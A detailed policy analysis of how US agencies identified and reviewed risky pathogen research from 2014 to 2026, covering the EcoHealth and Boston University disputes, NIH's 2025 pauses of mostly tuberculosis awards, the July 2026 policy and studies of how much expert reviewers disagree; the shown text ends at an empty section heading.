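Experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen followed a separate process. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The funder, NIH's infectious disease institute, flagged projects and contracts that it believed the pause covered in 18 letters to 14 institutions.

In December 2017 HHS replaced the pause with a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A pathogen qualified if someone had enhanced its transmissibility or virulence, and either the original or the enhanced version was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. If a funding agency reasonably expected a proposal to create, transfer or use such a pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to a department-level group, which weighed the risks and benefits before HHS funded the work.

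That group reviewed four projects in all. HHS's preparedness office describes them in ASPR's *Research Reviews*.

| Project | Year referred | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How H7N9 bird flu could become airborne | 2018 | Funded after changes to the terms |
| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Funded after changes to the terms |
| A network of influenza research centres | 2019 | Funded without the enhanced-pathogen work |
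| Not made public | 2024 | Not funded |

The first two had passed scientific review in 2013 and lost their funding for these experiments in the 2014 pause. The group decided that no safer method could answer the same questions equally well, and NIH released the money in 2019. The framework therefore led to the review of only two projects that the government had not already singled out.

Four reviews led to four interventions, which suggests that the reviewers took their job seriously. But four is a poor guide to how many risky proposals there were, because applicants who dropped an experiment before referral were not counted. According to GAO, a committee at the infectious disease institute let applicants choose, before it referred anything, whether to go to HHS for review, modify or remove the experiment, or submit a new proposal. The Congressional Research Service notes that HHS also did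 not publish how many projects, if any, were withdrawn after referral. The published record therefore doesn't show whether the framework deterred many experiments or none.

The 200 to 300 projects a year with listed agents are also the wrong denominator for these four, because the framework was not limited to the 15 agents. Nobody has published how many proposals the institute's committee considered.

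### What biosafety staff reported

The best outside evidence on these policies is a survey reported in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024). In March and April 2024 they sent it to 1,096 people, drawn from members of a professional biosafety association and the contacts that institutional biosafety committees had given NIH. About half answered at least part of it, and 520 of those worked in the United States. Most were biosafety staff, so they were usually describing other people's research.

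When asked whether their workplace did research subject to the policy on dual-use research of concern, 126 respondents said yes, 231 said no and 50 didn't know. When asked about research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, about 64 said yes, 254 said no and 44 didn't know. On each question, about one in eight didn't know, even though knowing this is part of their job.

The 64 who said yes came from at least 49 institutions, but only three institutions had ever submitted such research to HHS for review. If all 49 should have done so, at most about 6% did, and the true share would be lower if institutions that did not answer the survey also had such projects.

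Gillum and colleagues offer three explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is correct. Respondents may have understood the definition more broadly than HHS did, most of the work may have had no federal funding, or HHS may have missed most of the research it should have reviewed.

The first explanation probably accounts for much of the gap. The survey question covered research that "may generate" an enhanced pathogen, whereas the framework covered research that was "reasonably anticipated" to do so. A cautious biosafety officer could answer yes to the survey question for almost any genetic experiment on a coronavirus. The framework also defined the pathogen strictly, and respondents may not have applied that definition.

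Private funding is a weaker explanation. Of the 64 respondents, 23 worked for private organisations, but the survey's percentages imply that only about eight of them worked at for-profit firms and the rest at non-profits, which include many universities with federal grants. Some university projects could still have been funded privately or by another department, such as Defense or Agriculture. Only HHS set up a review process of this kind, so projects funded by other departments would have had no equivalent review group to go to.

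To find out how much HHS missed, someone would have to read the protocols at a random sample of the 49 institutions and check each protocol against the framework's definition. That would take a few weeks of expert time, and there is no sign that anyone has done it.

The survey also found that review practices varied with the number of biosafety specialists at an institution. At institutions with one specialist, 20% of respondents said that their workplace reviewed experiments outside the official dual-use policy, compared with 56% at institutions with five or more. The share who said that their workplace did enhanced-pathogen research also rose, from 4% at institutions with one specialist to 32% at those with five or more. Big research centres have both more staff and more dangerous projects, but larger teams may also notice more. If so, some small institutions have hazardous work that nobody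 there has recognised.

Few respondents had much time to look for research that the rule covered. About 70% spent at least three-quarters of their time on biosafety, which is mostly about accidents, and about 7% spent that much on biosecurity. University staff rated the financial support for overseeing enhanced pathogens at 1.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for select agents, for which the rules are legally binding.

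### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

Two disputes show how a project could go without department-level review even though people knew about it. The better known involves the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that received nearly $8 million from NIH between 2014 and 2021, according to The Intercept (2023). EcoHealth spent some of that money on coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

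In one experiment, researchers took a bat coronavirus called WIV1 and gave it spike proteins, which a virus uses to attach to cells, from eight other coronaviruses. The modified viruses could infect human cells. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics say the 2014 pause should have covered this work and HHS should later have reviewed it under the 2017 framework. Defenders answer that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the change had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither rule applied.

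NIH knew about EcoHealth's plan and asked in 2016 whether the pause applied to it. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and NIH agreed on one condition. If any of the combined viruses grew more than ten times as well as the parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments with that virus and tell NIH immediately. EcoHealth had itself proposed a limit of this kind.

The condition was sensible because it relied on a measurement instead of a prediction. In mice that carried the human receptor for the virus, some of the combined viruses produced well over ten times as much viral genetic material in the lungs as the parent strain did early in the infection. NIH said in October 2021 that EcoHealth should have reported this result right away.

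EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in its annual report of April 2018, and that NIH had read the report and continued the funding. It also argued that the test had counted copies of the virus's genes rather than measured the growth of live virus, and that the difference in counts had disappeared by the end of the experiment. This second argument has some force, since NIH's condition did not define growth. It is a weaker reason for not calling NIH, because the condition existed so that NIH could decide what an unexpected result meant.

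The department's inspector general blamed both sides in a January 2023 audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*. The audit found that EcoHealth had failed to notify NIH immediately, as The Intercept reported. NIH, in turn, had not followed up on a missing progress report until nearly two years after it was due, according to Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023). EcoHealth blamed the delay on NIH's online reporting system.

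The case is therefore mixed evidence about how reliably researchers flag their own work. The funder looked at the original plan and agreed with the researchers on whether the project needed special review. The later failure was first in reporting and then in review, since NIH did receive the April 2018 report but raised no concerns. Whether laboratory work of any kind started the COVID-19 pandemic is a separate question that remains open.

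### Boston University's combined coronavirus

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a preprint about a virus they had made by replacing the spike protein of an early strain of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, with that of the Omicron variant. In a type of mouse especially vulnerable to SARS-CoV-2, Omicron caused mild illness and no deaths, while the combined virus killed 80% of the mice.

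The university's biosafety committee and Boston's public health commission had approved the work. NIH's infectious disease institute, which the preprint named as a funder, had not known about it. Emily Erbelding, a division director there, told the news site STAT that the team had not described these experiments in its grant applications or made them clear in its progress reports.

The university said it had no duty to tell the institute, because federal money had paid for tools and techniques the team used and not for the experiment itself. It also denied that the work had made a virus more dangerous, since the early strain killed all the mice and the combined virus killed fewer.

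The second defence depends on which parent virus the combined virus is compared with. The combined virus was deadlier to these mice than Omicron but less deadly than the early strain. The 2017 framework defined an enhanced pathogen as one resulting from "the enhancement of the transmissibility and/or virulence of ...", which does not specify which parent to use. The scientists could reasonably say that they had started from the early strain and weakened it. A critic could just as reasonably point out that Omicron was the version then circulating, that it spread very well, and that nobody could have been sure beforehand how the combined virus would behave.

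No list of agents covered the Boston virus. SARS-CoV-2 was not among the 15 agents in the 2014 policy. In November 2021 HHS had classed some combined coronaviruses as select agents, but only those made by adding virulence genes from the original SARS virus to SARS-CoV-2, and both parts of the Boston virus came from SARS-CoV-2.

The first defence exposes a different gap. Laboratories mix their funds, and a scientist may develop a technique with one grant and use it with other money. If the duty to refer a project depends on the grant, the scientist has to decide which experiments the grant covers before anyone asks how dangerous they are. Boston's local committee did see this experiment, but no one outside the city with a national view of other laboratories' work did.

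### The 2023 findings and the policy of May 2024

Two official reports in early 2023 criticised the rules that had produced these disputes. One, by GAO, found that HHS had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" means. Funding agencies could interpret the phrase differently, so HHS could not be sure it was reviewing every proposal it should. GAO recommended that HHS write a standard, and still listed the recommendation as open in December 2025.

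The government's biosecurity advisory board thought the definition was too narrow. In its report, *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023), the board warned that the emphasis on pathogens likely to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could lead reviewers to overlook other research with pandemic potential. A virus that spreads very easily but kills only a small fraction of those it infects can still kill millions, yet a researcher could honestly conclude that it was not "highly" virulent.

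In May 2024 the White House science office issued a single policy to replace those of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It had two categories. The first, dual-use research of concern, expanded from 15 agents to all 68 select agents and toxins then regulated, plus most other microbes that need high containment. The second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. A pathogen now qualified if it could spread widely and would probably cause "moderate to severe disease", and it no longer mattered how dangerous the starting microbe had been.

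The new policy also made researchers the first to judge whether their work needed review, a change that received less attention than the wider scope. Under the 2014 policy, anyone who used a listed agent had to go to the review entity. In its plan for applying the new policy, NIH (2025) told researchers to assess their own work first and to go to the review entity with any project they considered potentially within one of the two categories. Notre Dame's form follows the same order. Many more projects would have come under the policy, but if a researcher wrongly answered "no" about the effects of an experiment, someone else would have been less likely to review it. Whether the catch rate would have risen depends on how often researchers make that mistake, which none of the published figures from 2012 to 2024 measure.

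NIH planned to start requiring assessments on May 6, 2025, for projects already under way as well as new ones. Those assessments would have given a first indication of how much the short list had left out. On May 5 the president issued an executive order to revise or replace the policy, and on May 7 NIH withdrew its plan.

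## The 2025 order to find dangerous gain-of-function projects

Executive Order 14292 of May 5, 2025, stopped the 2024 policy. It also led two groups to search much of the same research for hazards within a few weeks of each other, which rarely happens. NIH told all the institutions it funds to review their own projects, while staff at its infectious disease institute drew up their own list of hazardous projects. NIH's leadership then overruled the staff on which projects belonged on that list.

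According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order required the White House science office to write guidance for ending federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or countries with weak oversight, and for suspending it in the United States until a new policy was ready. The office had 120 days, until early September 2025, to produce that policy, but it took until July 2026.

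A project counted as dangerous gain-of-function research if it sought or achieved one of seven outcomes and could have "significant societal consequences". The outcomes were nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2014 policy, but the order dropped that policy's list of 15 agents, so anyone working with an infectious agent or toxin now had to assess their work for these outcomes. The definition gave no measure of significance and did not even require the consequences to be harmful.

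### Twelve days to search

NIH's first request, the *Implementation Update* (2025) of May 7, told institutions to look for "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research among their ongoing projects and to work out how they could safely halt it. It set no deadline and did not ask for a report.

NIH made the second request on June 18, in its next *Implementation Update* (2025). It said it would suspend all domestic projects that met the definition and would accept no requests for exceptions. Institutions had until June 30 to search their research and report any such project that NIH had not already identified. The search had to include unfunded collaborations, a phrase that puzzled universities. NIH told COGR (2025), an association of research institutions, that the phrase meant work receiving significant NIH help other than money. NIH also advised institutions to report any project they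 were unsure about.

The University of Michigan (2025) gave its faculty a week, until June 25, to report any work they believed might meet the definition. They had to fill in a self-assessment or contact the biosafety committee's staff. The staff then helped decide whether the work qualified, and the university handled any report to NIH. The form's name referred to the two categories of the 2024 policy, whose implementation NIH had just dropped. Scientists who saw no problem with their work didn't have to respond, so the staff had no list of negative answers to check. The committee promised to email detailed guidance to the scientists already registered with it, who were probably the ones most used to thinking about biological hazards.

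The Department of Agriculture ran a similar search with a different threshold. It asked for a spreadsheet, due on June 27, of projects that met the definition or had "the potential to meet" it. A university funded by both departments therefore had to apply a broader test to its crop and livestock research than to its medical research within the same two weeks.

An institution that reported a project to NIH could expect to lose that project's funding, at least temporarily. The June notice listed no penalty for failing to report one. NIH advised institutions to report doubtful cases, but a university had to weigh that advice against the risk to the salaries of everyone on the grant.

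### The list inside NIH

NIH described its internal search in a post on X, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. The director's office asked the infectious disease institute for projects that "could potentially fall under" the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The institute's staff identified them, but then removed those they judged not to be dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH called this assessment inappropriate. Matthew Memoli, its principal deputy director, ordered the staff to submit the full list, and NIH said that a final decision on each project would follow under the new policy.

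As a result, NIH paused more than 40 awards, according to Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025), which draws on press reports. The group campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C. By its count, at least 22 of the paused awards were for tuberculosis research. Some institutions told COGR that NIH had paused a project in error because the work had already ended or did not fit the definition. NIH often wanted an answer to its letters within a day or two.

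Treatment Action Group also cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe. If the two counts cover the same awards, the staff had cleared about half of the tuberculosis projects that NIH then paused. The staff and the leadership reached different results on the same projects because the leadership paused any project that might be dangerous, while the staff paused only those they thought were.

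NIH's documents support both readings. The May notice referred to "potential" dangerous research, as the leadership later did. But the June notice suspended projects "meeting the definition", and someone has to assess a project to know whether it meets a definition. NIH also asked institutions to report projects that met the definition. A university that followed this request and left out projects it had considered and cleared was doing what NIH faulted its own staff for.

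### What the two searches could have measured

Because the same research was searched twice, the two-list formula could in principle estimate how many projects both searches missed. Of the three numbers it needs, only the length of NIH's list is even roughly known. NIH has not published how many reports it received by June 30 or how many of those projects its staff had already found. The length of the staff's shortened list is not public either.

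The June notice could have ruined the comparison, because it required institutions to report only projects that NIH had not identified. If institutions had known NIH's list, they would have left those projects out, the two lists would have had no projects in common, and the formula would have required dividing by zero. But institutions mostly seem to have searched without knowing what NIH had found, because its pause letters began to arrive shortly after the deadline. The two searches were therefore close to independent, as the method requires, and NIH could still publish the three numbers.

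They would be hard to interpret, though, because they depend heavily on what counts as an entry on NIH's list. Treatment Action Group reports that Memoli named another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter to the White House, without saying who had picked them. Adding these to the 40 or so paused awards makes the list about five times as long. If institutions thought all 172 were harmless and reported none of them, the estimated number of hazardous projects would also rise about fivefold, even though no one had discovered a new hazard.

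The threat of suspension would distort the estimate in the opposite direction. An institution reluctant to lose money might have reported only projects it could not plausibly deny, such as work to make a flu virus more transmissible. NIH's staff would have found most of those too, so the two searches would seem to have missed almost nothing.

The number of paused projects is also a poor measure of what earlier rules had missed. HHS's framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens produced four reviews in more than seven years, while NIH paused about ten times as many awards within weeks, but the framework covered a much narrower class of research. The 2014 list of agents also left out the tuberculosis bacterium. The federal government had probably never asked about dual use in most of the paused tuberculosis projects, so their absence from earlier counts does not mean anyone had overlooked or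 hidden them.

### Whether the paused work was dangerous

The dispute over tuberculosis is mainly about one of the seven outcomes, making an agent resistant to useful treatments. Twelve of the paused tuberculosis awards fell under this outcome, according to Treatment Action Group. The group argues that most of the paused studies used common methods to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and that some were meant to weaken the bacterium. It adds that drug resistance is already widespread in nature, and that scientists develop better drugs by understanding it.

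The American Society for Microbiology made a similar complaint to NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, in its *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* (2025), written on behalf of 40 organisations. It said that NIH had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had performed safely for more than 40 years, and that conflicting interpretations inside the government had left scientists unsure what the order covered. Many of the signatories represent scientists who depend on NIH grants, so they had an interest in a narrow definition. A long safety record is also better evidence about accidents than about deliberate misuse, which may need to happen only once to do serious harm.

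Still, the critics are probably right about most of the tuberculosis work. The order covered only research that could have significant consequences for society. A laboratory strain that resists an important drug would be dangerous to anyone it infected, but it would add little to the harm done by a disease that already kills more than a million people a year and has many resistant strains. The institute's staff, who knew the projects best, seem to have reached the same conclusion about roughly half of them.

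NIH's leadership had a reasonable argument that the staff were not the right people to decide. They worked for the institute that had chosen and funded these projects, so their review was close to a funder identifying its own dangerous projects. The same institute had long handled the referrals that produced only four department-level reviews. If the government wanted an independent judgment, it made some sense to pause every doubtful project for a few months and let a new body review them.

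That argument depends on the pause being short. With the new policy more than ten months late, a precaution that might have interrupted a laboratory's work for one season had interrupted it for more than a year, and no independent reviewer had looked at the projects in the meantime.

### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government policy that replaced the earlier rules kept the seven outcomes but changed other parts of the definition. The consequences now have to be "negative", a requirement oddly missing from the order. Research also counts if it has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the outcomes, even if the scientist is not trying to produce it. The policy also covers agents that harm animals, plants, food or materials as well as people.

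Investigators still make the first judgment, but they now choose from three answers instead of the two offered in the June 2025 search. A project can be banned research, potential dangerous gain-of-function research that needs federal review, or neither. The second option should make it easier for scientists to be honest, because they can raise doubts without automatically losing the grant.

However, the policy does not clearly distinguish the first two answers. Research is banned rather than sent for review if it poses a "substantial risk", but the policy does not define that term. It says reviewers may approve potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, but also that a risk mitigation plan is not a plan for allowing such research. And it says scientists should halt funded work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research", which a cautious person could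 take to include much of microbiology.

Scientists must keep assessing their projects after they receive a grant. If a project may have met the full definition, the scientist must stop work immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. EcoHealth and NIH argued for years over whether a line in an annual report was enough notice, and under this rule it clearly would not be.

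The new policy would also have changed how other cases began. The mousepox experiment made vaccination less effective, which is one of the seven outcomes, so the researchers would at least have had to consider the question. At Boston University, the dispute was partly over which grant had paid for the combined coronavirus. Institutions that take federal life-science money must now evaluate all their life-science research, whoever pays for it, and report any privately funded work of concern to their main federal funder once a year. But an annual report can easily come after the experiment, and the policy doesn't specify which parent virus a combined virus should be compared with.

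The ban still exempts purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, so the 2005 paper on poisoning the milk supply would again have been exempt. The policy does apply if someone plans to make a dangerous agent designed by a computer model. The White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

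### The review body and the penalties

The largest change is a single independent review body for the whole government. Its members will be officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The policy requires it to publish, or at least provide, their names and confirmation that they have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence and defence agencies will be able to share what they know, which may help because Rappert saw that earlier reviewers knew little about attackers. The body makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. In a declared health emergency, or when the research is critical to national security, agencies can request a review within 30 days.

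The body will see more than the projects that researchers flag, because funding agencies also look for ones the researchers missed. Agencies must keep records of the attestations, including the negative ones that Notre Dame's form never collected, so somebody could calculate a referral rate. The body's random audits could also provide the first estimate of a catch rate for this kind of research. But the policy requires the body to report publicly only on its recommendations, so it could find many mistaken negative answers without publishing anything about them.

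The government can penalise the institution as well as the scientist, because it may treat one researcher's violation as the employer's. New awards should state that compliance is "material" to payment under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover three times its losses from those who knowingly deceive it, and lets whistleblowers sue on its behalf for a share of the money. Junior members of a laboratory could therefore become an effective check on a scientist's judgment of the risks, since few outsiders know the experiments as well. An honest misjudgment should not lead to liability under that law, but a scientist who fails to recognise dangerous results during a project can still lose funding under the policy.

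Harsh penalties for wrongly answering "no" should produce more flags than the June 2025 search did, including more false alarms. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls on risky pathogen research, told reporters that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that it was a step towards holding other countries to American standards, but that at home the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

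Bhattacharya presented the policy as the fulfilment of a promise from his confirmation hearing. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he stressed that it was the first explicit ban on research that could significantly endanger American lives. The ban is clearer than anything before it about what happens to dangerous research, but investigators have to decide which research is dangerous, and the policy is much less clear about that.

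### Where implementation stands

The policy's deadlines run from its date, July 20, 2026. Agencies had until October 18 (90 days) to set up the review body and until November 17 (120 days) to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review entities and start annual training.

The review body appears to be late. In early December 2026, ASPR still described it in the future tense and had posted no reviews. ASPR said that a federally funded research centre, an outside organisation under contract to the government, would run the body to protect its independence, and that details would follow. It is not clear whether NIH issued its guidance by the November date.

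The delay matters most to the laboratories whose projects NIH stopped in 2025. NIH said in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until both the guidance and the review body were in place, so many have probably been waiting since the summer of 2025. Once the review body starts work, it can judge the projects that NIH's staff wanted to clear and its leadership wanted to stop. The body's first annual report may show how many of these it thought were dangerous.

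## How far experts agree on which projects are dangerous

Experienced reviewers disagree about which projects are dangerous, at least when the work is borderline, much as NIH's staff and leadership did. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) compared how 18 experienced dual-use reviewers and 49 students of synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, judged the same four projects.

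The projects were real entries to iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams, mostly undergraduates, spend a summer on a synthetic biology project. A separate group of experts had helped pick them because they were concerning enough to deserve a review.

| Project | Possible misuse | Experts who endorsed stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Using insects to spread a virus that protects crops from bacteria | Spreading harmful viruses the same way | 2 of 8 |
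| Building proteins from amino acids that nature doesn't use | Evading the screening of DNA orders, or designing new toxins | None |
| Helping a fungus that kills cockroaches to evade their immune systems | Making other pathogens deadlier | None |
| Making psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, in bacteria | Cheap production of an illegal drug | 1 of 8 |

None of the four involved an agent or experiment listed in the 2014 or 2024 US policies, so no institution would have had to review them.

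Participants read four to eight pages about a project, condensed from a safety form that the student team had filled in. They then answered questions, adapted from NIH's 2014 guide, about how someone might misuse the work, how likely that was, and what good the project might do. Finally, they rated its dual-use risk from 1 to 5 and chose among eight safeguards, which ranged from extra training to stopping the project. Each project had 8 to 11 expert assessors and 27 to 30 student assessors.

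### What the experts disagreed about

On two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two experts picked at random agreed on whether to recommend about 60% of the safeguards, which is little better than chance. The average expert recommended 2.43 of the eight safeguards, or about 30%, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Agreement was 81% on whether to modify or stop a project, mainly because few experts wanted to do either, and 53% on the other six safeguards.

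The experts disagreed even more about how common dangerous projects are. Given the US definition, they estimated what percentage of current synthetic biology "has the potential to be" dual-use research of concern. Their answers ranged from 3% to 100% and averaged 46%. Some of this spread probably comes from the vague word "potential", which the 2026 policy also uses. An expert who answered 100% may have meant that somebody could misuse almost anything, while one who answered 3% may have meant that few projects are likely to cause harm.

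The experts' risk ratings were as spread out as the students', although the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. Their estimates of how common dual-use work is varied more. On average, the experts rated the projects about 0.6 points less risky. Much of that gap came from the psilocybin project, which experts rated at 1.8 and students at 3.5. Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as dual use, which the instructions could have specified.

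The experts gave their lowest average rating, 1.6, to the cockroach fungus, which iGEM regards as a near miss. The team had built in a "kill switch" to stop the fungus spreading but had not addressed how others might misuse its methods, and iGEM added new rules on gain-of-function projects in 2019. The experts may still have been right, because a near miss can be a failure of procedure in a project that was never very dangerous. The 0.2-point gap between the fungus and the psilocybin project also means little with so few raters. But the experts were reading a summary of the team's own safety form. If researchers haven't thought about misuse, their description gives a second reader less information about it, and that reader may miss the same hazard.

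### Whether answering questions changes people's minds

The students rated each project twice, once right after reading about it and again after the questions from the government guide. Their average rating did not change for any of the four projects. That is discouraging for self-assessment forms, whose structured questions are meant to help researchers see risks they would otherwise overlook.

This is only weak evidence against the forms, though. The test compared averages, so it would have missed students who changed their minds in opposite directions. The experts also gave only one rating. In the 2007 survey of American scientists, a list of specific categories identified work that a general question about dual use would have missed. Questions may be better at getting people to report a particular feature of an experiment than at changing their overall sense of how risky it is.

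Greene and colleagues also tested whether people thought a project was safer if they were excited about it or familiar with its topic, and found no such correlation. This is mildly reassuring about researchers' ability to flag their own dangerous work, but no grant or degree depended on the participants' answers.

### What a committee of five would miss

Greene and colleagues used their results to estimate how often a review entity of five, the minimum size, would include nobody who wanted to stop a given project. If members are drawn at random from a large pool of experts, the chance is:

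(1 − share of experts who would stop it)⁵

Two of eight experts endorsed stopping the insect project, so about a quarter of five-member committees (0.75⁵, or 23.7%) would have no member who wanted to stop it. Only one of eight endorsed stopping the psilocybin project, so about half of committees (0.875⁵, or 51.3%) would have no member who wanted to stop that one.

These percentages are much less certain than they look. With only eight raters, the true share of experts who would stop the insect project could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. The chance that nobody on a committee would stop it would then range from 85% to less than 1%. "Endorsed" also included experts who only thought the team should seriously consider stopping.

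Greene and colleagues warn that when a group already agrees, discussion tends to harden its view. *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, a review of research on COVID-19 policies, suggests that one critic can have a lot of influence. Its three reviewers rated the strength of each study separately, then agreed on a joint rating. The joint rating equalled the lowest individual rating in 21 of 27 cases and was one point above it in the other six. Apparently a reviewer who had spotted a flaw could usually persuade the others. A flaw in a published study is easier to demonstrate than a future misuse, but if hazard reviews work at all similarly, a committee's verdict could depend on whether it includes one worried person.

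The iGEM study probably overstates how much experts disagree about research in general. The competition bans work that needs high containment, and the pilot survey had screened out projects that raised little concern, so nearly everything left was borderline. The reviewers also worked alone and could not ask the teams questions, and several complained that they had too little information. The results are a poor guide to how experts would judge an experiment to make bird flu spread between mammals, or a routine study of yeast. They are more useful for doubtful cases, where researchers most need to know what a reviewer would say.

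### Whether whole committees agree better

Nobody seems to have given the same dual-use projects to several real review entities. The closest substitute is a study of research ethics committees, which mainly protect participants in medical studies. In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues had three committees in one English health region review the same 18 applications in 2004 and 2005. Each committee received most of them as dummy applications, mixed in with its ordinary work and not marked as dummies.

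All three committees reached the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications. But 42 of the 54 decisions were "provisional", meaning that the committee wanted changes or more information, so the committees would probably have agreed often by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.286 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.73). The rejections are more relevant here because they were rare, as findings that research is dangerous are meant to be. Six applications were rejected by at least one committee, but only one was rejected by all three.

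In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) compared far more committees on fewer studies. Of 15 English committees that considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine, nine gave a provisional opinion and six rejected it. A study of sleeping boxes for babies split 20 committees 15 to 5. The committees also worried about different things. Of the 130 separate themes they raised about the herbal trial, only eight came up in more than half of the committees.

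In a third exercise, 12 committees reviewed a trial of feeding premature babies around the time of blood transfusions, without knowing that anyone was comparing them. Nine eventually approved it and three refused. Ten committees first asked for a written response, and eight of them then approved the trial, which supports the view that reviewers who can question researchers disagree less. The three that refused all objected in principle to the trial's opt-out rule, under which babies were enrolled unless their parents declined, and more information about the trial would not have changed that objection.

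Dual-use reviewers can also remain divided over facts after a long discussion. The US advisory board, NSABB, voted 12 to 6 to publish Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper after questioning the scientists and hearing a classified briefing. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets, while the minority thought they did. A random panel of five of those 18 members would have voted against publication about 18% of the time.

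Discussion can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research grants, cites earlier work in which discussion reduced disagreement within panels but did not make the final scores more reliable. Different panels may each reach agreement, but on different answers. Low agreement is not inevitable, since the Marie Curie reviewers agreed closely even before they met, perhaps partly because the proposals were generally strong.

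### The limit on any self-flag

The share of dangerous projects that researchers flag depends on which expert decides what counts as dangerous, so disagreement among experts limits how well even a perfect researcher could do. Researchers trained to judge exactly as one expert does would still miss projects that only another expert would flag.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single reviewer, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from the reviewers or chance, was between 0.18 and 0.29. The square root of reliability, here 0.42 to 0.54, is the highest possible correlation between one reviewer's scores and the applications' "true" scores, meaning the average each would get from a very large number of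 reviewers. So even an applicant who knew the true score would often predict a single reviewer's score poorly.

Averaging reviewers' scores improves reliability slowly. By the standard formula, the mean of five reviewers' scores would have a reliability of about 0.52 to 0.67. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability. Choosing better reviewers might not help much either. Reviewers selected for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than the others, and stable differences between individual reviewers explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

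People may agree more about danger than about quality. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of dual-use cyber risks in language models, three annotators scored 430 items. Any two annotators gave the same score 52.5% of the time and were within one band of each other 86.8% of the time. Overall agreement was 0.615, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is well above the figure for the three ethics committees, though the two statistics aren't strictly comparable. This level of agreement would still leave many disputes over items near a cut-off, where a one-band difference decides whether somebody raises a flag.

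### Narrower questions

Agreement is much higher when the question is narrow. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, ran 1.1 million sequences through four such tools. The results clearly supported either flagging or not flagging 80.5% of the sequences. For 4.4%, at least one tool flagged the sequence and at least one cleared it. Scientists understand most of the rest too poorly to classify them.

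The developers and other specialists then spent 11 months writing shared rules for disputed cases. The rules cut the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% for controlled viruses, which had been the main focus, and by 10.7% overall. The developers accepted the rules and updated their software. This shows that experts can settle many disagreements by writing down what they mean, but it doesn't show that their answers are correct. Alexanian and colleagues make the same caveat about agreement between tools.

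Reviewers of whole projects could copy part of this approach, but their task is harder because they must guess both the result and what people will do with it. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* describes a dilemma for ethics boards, which can either follow fixed rules that leave out morally relevant factors or use their discretion and be inconsistent. Discretion is easier to defend when a board is protecting patients at its own hospital than when it is reviewing a dual-use project, which can harm people anywhere. Greene and colleagues point out that if institutions apply different standards of acceptable risk, those standards can't all match what the public would accept.

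Where experts can't agree, Greene and colleagues suggest making precautions easy enough that the disagreement matters less. Participants recommended better security for the psilocybin project more than 80% of the time, so institutions could require it by default for work on psychoactive compounds. Researchers would then only have to know which compound they were making, which is far easier than judging whether their project is dangerous.

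## What the records of institutional biosafety committees show

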